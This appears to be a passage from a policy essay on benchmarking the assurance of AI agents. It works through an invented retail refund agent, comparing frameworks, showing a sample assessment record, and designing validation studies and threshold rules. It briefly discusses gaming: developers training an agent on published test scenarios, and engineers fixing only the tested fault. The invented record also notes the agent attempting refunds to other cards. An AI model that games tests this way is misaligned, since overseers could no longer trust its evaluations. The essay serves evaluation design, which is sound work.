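| 1. Agree on the vocabulary | Two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. | If the vocabulary is not usable as written |
| 2. Produce Level 1 Profiles | Businesses and risk committees use them, at a credible cost. | If they cost too much, with few savings at scale, or don't help anyone make a decision |
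| 3. Test for Level 2 | Institutions find things that surprise them, such as a documented control that nobody configured. | If the findings don't justify the cost of testing |
| 4. Settle independence | Rules for assessors' qualifications, conflicts of interest and access to evidence | None stated |
| 5. Build the shared environment | The first comparable results | None stated |

The plan's stopping points are a strength, but they end before phase 5, which will probably cost the most. A sensible condition for that phase would be to stop if rankings in the shared environment are unrelated to error rates in live use.

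The draft lists eight limitations. Three restrict what a Profile can show: agents change between assessments, test environments leave out much of production, and Levels 1 and 2 rely on self-assurance. Firms also have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and the measures of human approval still need calibration. The lists of domains, actions and controls will need constant maintenance, and a faulty platform claim would undermine every Profile built on it. Finally, a Profile does not cover fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer compliance or cybersecurity, so a retailer could hold one for an agent that treats some customers unfairly.

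Some institutions with older systems can't list every tool that an agent can reach. Hsu and colleagues ask for comments on whether to accommodate such systems or record the missing list as a gap. Recording a gap seems better, because an assessor can't test whether a prohibition holds for tools that nobody knows about.

### What the rival proposals add

R-BED grades each control separately, from L0 to L3. At L0 the control exists, at L1 someone has reviewed its design, at L2 tests show it meets a threshold fixed in advance, and at L3 an independent party has verified those tests. The Profile is less precise because it gives the whole set of controls one level. Under R-BED, the retailer's $200 limit could be at L3 while its daily comparison was still at L0, and the bank would see which one needed work.

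R-BED also has a more detailed method for deciding what to retest, which lists the components each piece of evidence depends on and how critical each component is. A major model update would invalidate tests of how the agent responds to customers, but the test of the payment limit could remain valid if it didn't depend on the model. The default rules are only illustrative, and they don't account for small changes that add up to a large one. Srivastava, who works alone, states that nobody has validated any part of the method empirically.

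*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes scoring agents on 12 dimensions, such as authority, tool safety and human oversight, with five maturity levels for each. Its most useful idea is to replay an action after changing the conditions. For example, a tester could submit a $450 refund with a valid approval, then withdraw the approval and submit the same refund again. The payment system should refuse the second request. *CAGE-1* bases the deployment decision on risk-adjusted maturity scores. It would also need minimum requirements, so that a high score on planning couldn't offset a missing payment limit.

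Under a helpful rule in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a framework gets no credit for telling an organisation to do something unless it also supplies the template or data format for doing it. A benchmark that said "keep suitable logs" would get credit only if it also supplied, for example, a log template with fields for the amount, card and approver.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's SAFR, published in July 2026, complements the Profile. Hsu and colleagues describe it as a model for checking an agent's identity, authority and limits before each action. These checks could stop a bad refund, and a Profile would give the bank evidence that they exist.

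The proposals overlap a lot. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) acknowledges earlier work, including TAIP and DEMM-Bench, on most of its elements and presents its contribution as a synthesis. The field's greatest need is probably evidence about which of these ideas work.

### The refund agent's completed record

AIUC noted in its response to the FSB that boards, auditors and engineers need different amounts of detail but benefit from consistent underlying evidence. The invented record below is a one-page version for the retailer's bank. It covers three of the five controls and assumes the retailer went ahead in March without adding a check for recorded returns.

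| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 1 to 31 March, under configuration 14 and version 3 of the refund policy, no refund broke a prohibition and at most 50 refunds of $200 or less had no matching return. |
| Not covered | Customers whom the agent wrongly refused, gift cards, other countries and the accuracy of the agent's messages |
| Assessor | An outside firm that the retailer pays. Its independence grade is 1, because the retailer could alter the warehouse's record. |
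| First floor: prohibitions | Supported. The assessor checked all 10,000 refunds and found no breach. |
| Second floor: returns | Contradicted. 54 small refunds had no matching return. |
| Test of the agent | In 400 test conversations, the agent requested 12 refunds to a different card. The payment system refused all 12. |
| Undecidable | Who submitted the 35 payments that are missing from the agent's log |
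| No verdict | Whether employees catch enough errors, because the retailer set no minimum |
| Conclusion | The claim fails. The agent may not pay small refunds by itself until the payment system checks for a recorded return and passes a retest. |
| Expiry | The verdict on March stands. The test results lapse on 30 April, or sooner after a material change. |

| Control | Suitably designed? | Implemented? | Operating effectively in March? |
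|---|---|---|---|
| $200 limit on each order | Yes. It applies to the order's total. | Yes. After the repair, the system refused the third of three $80 payments on one order. | Yes. No order went above $200 without approval, and nobody changed the setting. |
| Employee's approval | Yes. The payment waits for a decision. | Yes. The approval system records the amount and card. | Partly. All 500 large refunds had approval, but employees caught only 48 of 60 planted errors. |
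| Daily comparison with returns | No. The 51st unmatched refund can go out before anyone looks. | Yes. Staff have the records and a procedure. | Staff did it every day, but it didn't keep the count to 50. |

The agent has a good average, with a matching return for 9,446 of its 9,500 small refunds (99.4%), but the second floor still blocks approval. The undecidable payments can't change this, because all 54 unmatched refunds appear in both the agent's log and the payment processor's record.

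The retailer accepted the limit of 50 before March began, so the agent is blocked even though the four refunds over the limit were worth at most $800. Someone with authority could accept a higher loss for April. If the retailer keeps the limit at 50 and wants to exceed it in at most one month in 20, the agent can average no more than about 40 unmatched refunds a month.

### Would two assessors agree?

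The benchmark also needs testing. In a first study, two assessors could classify the same 50 deployments without consulting each other. The set should include difficult cases, such as a refund the retailer might be able to recover. Mirto and colleagues used a suitable procedure to sort papers on agent validation. Two raters independently coded all 262 papers, using definitions the team had fixed beforehand.

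Simple agreement can be misleading if most deployments fall into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each assessor puts 80% of the deployments at tier T3 and the rest at T2, and they agree on 40 of the 50. Observed agreement is 80%, but chance alone would produce 68%, so κ is only 0.375. Srivastava proposes testing whether reviewers agree more than chance, and this result might well pass. A bank should want more, because the assessors still disagreed on one deployment in five.

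### Would it find planted faults and deleted records?

The organiser of a second study could prepare several versions of one deployment and its records. The assessors would not know which version they had.

| What the organiser changed | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The claim is supported. |
| Added a $450 refund without approval | The claim is contradicted. |
| Added the same refund and deleted the approval log for that hour | The claim is undecidable. |
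| Made the limit reset at midnight, though no refund exploited this | The month's refunds conform, but the limit fails its test. |

Half the assessors, chosen at random, would use the benchmark, and the others would use their normal methods. If assessors found 60% of the faults with their normal methods and 80% with the benchmark, the study would need about 82 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One assessor's attempts are not independent of each other, so the study would actually need more.

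The study should report each kind of mistake separately, because calling a claim "supported" when the log is missing is worse than asking for records that turn out not to matter. The organiser also has to count clean versions that fail.

### Does passing predict fewer incidents?

An easy first test of a benchmark is to give assessors records from before an incident in past deployments, mixed with records from deployments that had no incident. If the benchmark works, assessors who use it should find the weakness behind the incident more often than those who don't. Srivastava proposes a similar reconstruction. The organiser would have to avoid famous cases, since assessors might remember what went wrong.

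A better test would assess perhaps 200 live deployments and follow them for six months. People who don't know the assessment results would count the agents' errors using independent records. Deployments that passed should make fewer errors per 10,000 actions than those that failed. The benchmark should also predict errors better than a simpler measure, such as last month's error rate. Otherwise, the bank could ask for that number instead of an assessment.

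Firms would repair some faults during the six months, so the researchers would need to record every repair. Even a clear difference between the groups could be a selection effect. To rule that out, the organiser could assess a random half of the deployments immediately and the rest six months later, then compare the errors in the two halves during the wait. Either study would mostly measure common mistakes, and an agent that makes few small mistakes could still make a very large one.

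### What would it cost?

Hsu and colleagues plan to measure the effort of producing Level 1 Profiles. A full study of the burden would also record assessors' fees, engineers' time and how many weeks the approval process delayed a good agent. It should include small firms, which spread the fixed costs over fewer agents.

The benefit to weigh against this cost is the number of decisions that the assessments changed. One bad day could cost the retailer about $60,000, so assessments costing $12,000 each would pay for themselves if at least one in five prevented such a day. If nearly every assessment only confirmed what the firm already knew, the benchmark would have to be much cheaper or apply only to agents that could do more damage.

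### Fixed or proportionate thresholds?

A fixed threshold makes results easy to compare and is hard to manipulate, but one number won't suit every firm. AIUC asked the FSB to avoid universal numerical thresholds for deciding which uses of AI are material. Firms that set their own thresholds, though, can choose lenient ones.

The benchmark could use the same method for every firm, setting each firm's floor from the monthly loss the firm says it accepts. The retailer accepts $10,000, which allows 50 improper refunds of $200. A furniture shop that accepted the same loss but paid refunds of $2,000 would be allowed five. The report would print the accepted loss beside the result, so the bank could see whether a firm had passed because it accepted a very large loss.

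This works when the firm bears the loss, but it is much less acceptable when someone else does. A retailer, for example, shouldn't decide how many customers' home addresses its agent may leak. The benchmark should therefore set fixed limits on harm to others. Under a similar rule in R-BED, an institution can't set aside a categorical prohibition to gain a business benefit.

### Secret or public scenarios?

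Whether a benchmark should publish its scenarios depends on what the test examines. Publishing them lets firms prepare and lets outsiders criticise the test, but it also makes it easier for an agent to do well by learning the answers. If a payment system refuses every request above its limit, knowing the test in advance gives the retailer no advantage. But advance knowledge could help in a test of how an agent responds to a dishonest customer, because the agent's developers could train it on the exact conversation.

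The benchmark could therefore publish the types of scenario, the scoring rules and some old cases, while keeping the current cases secret. Some details of the payment-limit tests also need to stay secret, or engineers could fix the midnight reset and leave a weekly one unfixed. A firm that fails a case should be able to see it and challenge the result. The organiser would then retire the case.

### One core or separate benchmarks?

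Separate benchmarks for banks, hospitals and shops would suit each sector's risks and regulators. But a vendor selling one agent to all three would have to produce three sets of evidence, and assessors would have to learn three methods.

Most of the nine parts don't depend on the sector. The form of the claim, the three questions, the rules for missing evidence and the independence requirements would be the same for a refund as for a prescription. The floors, action types and scenarios would differ, so they could go in sector annexes. Within finance, Hsu and colleagues similarly standardise the structure for describing a use case and leave institutions to write the individual use cases.

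The sector annexes would need their own tests because, as the Princeton tracker shows, reliability depends heavily on the type of task. An agent that is reliable at open-ended reasoning may struggle with structured customer service. Writing tests for every sector at once would be impractical, but the annexes could start with tasks for which systems are close to real-world use, as MLCommons (2026) plans to do for its product benchmarks. Refunds would be a good early choice because agents already pay them, the errors are easy to count, and a payment processor keeps an independent record.
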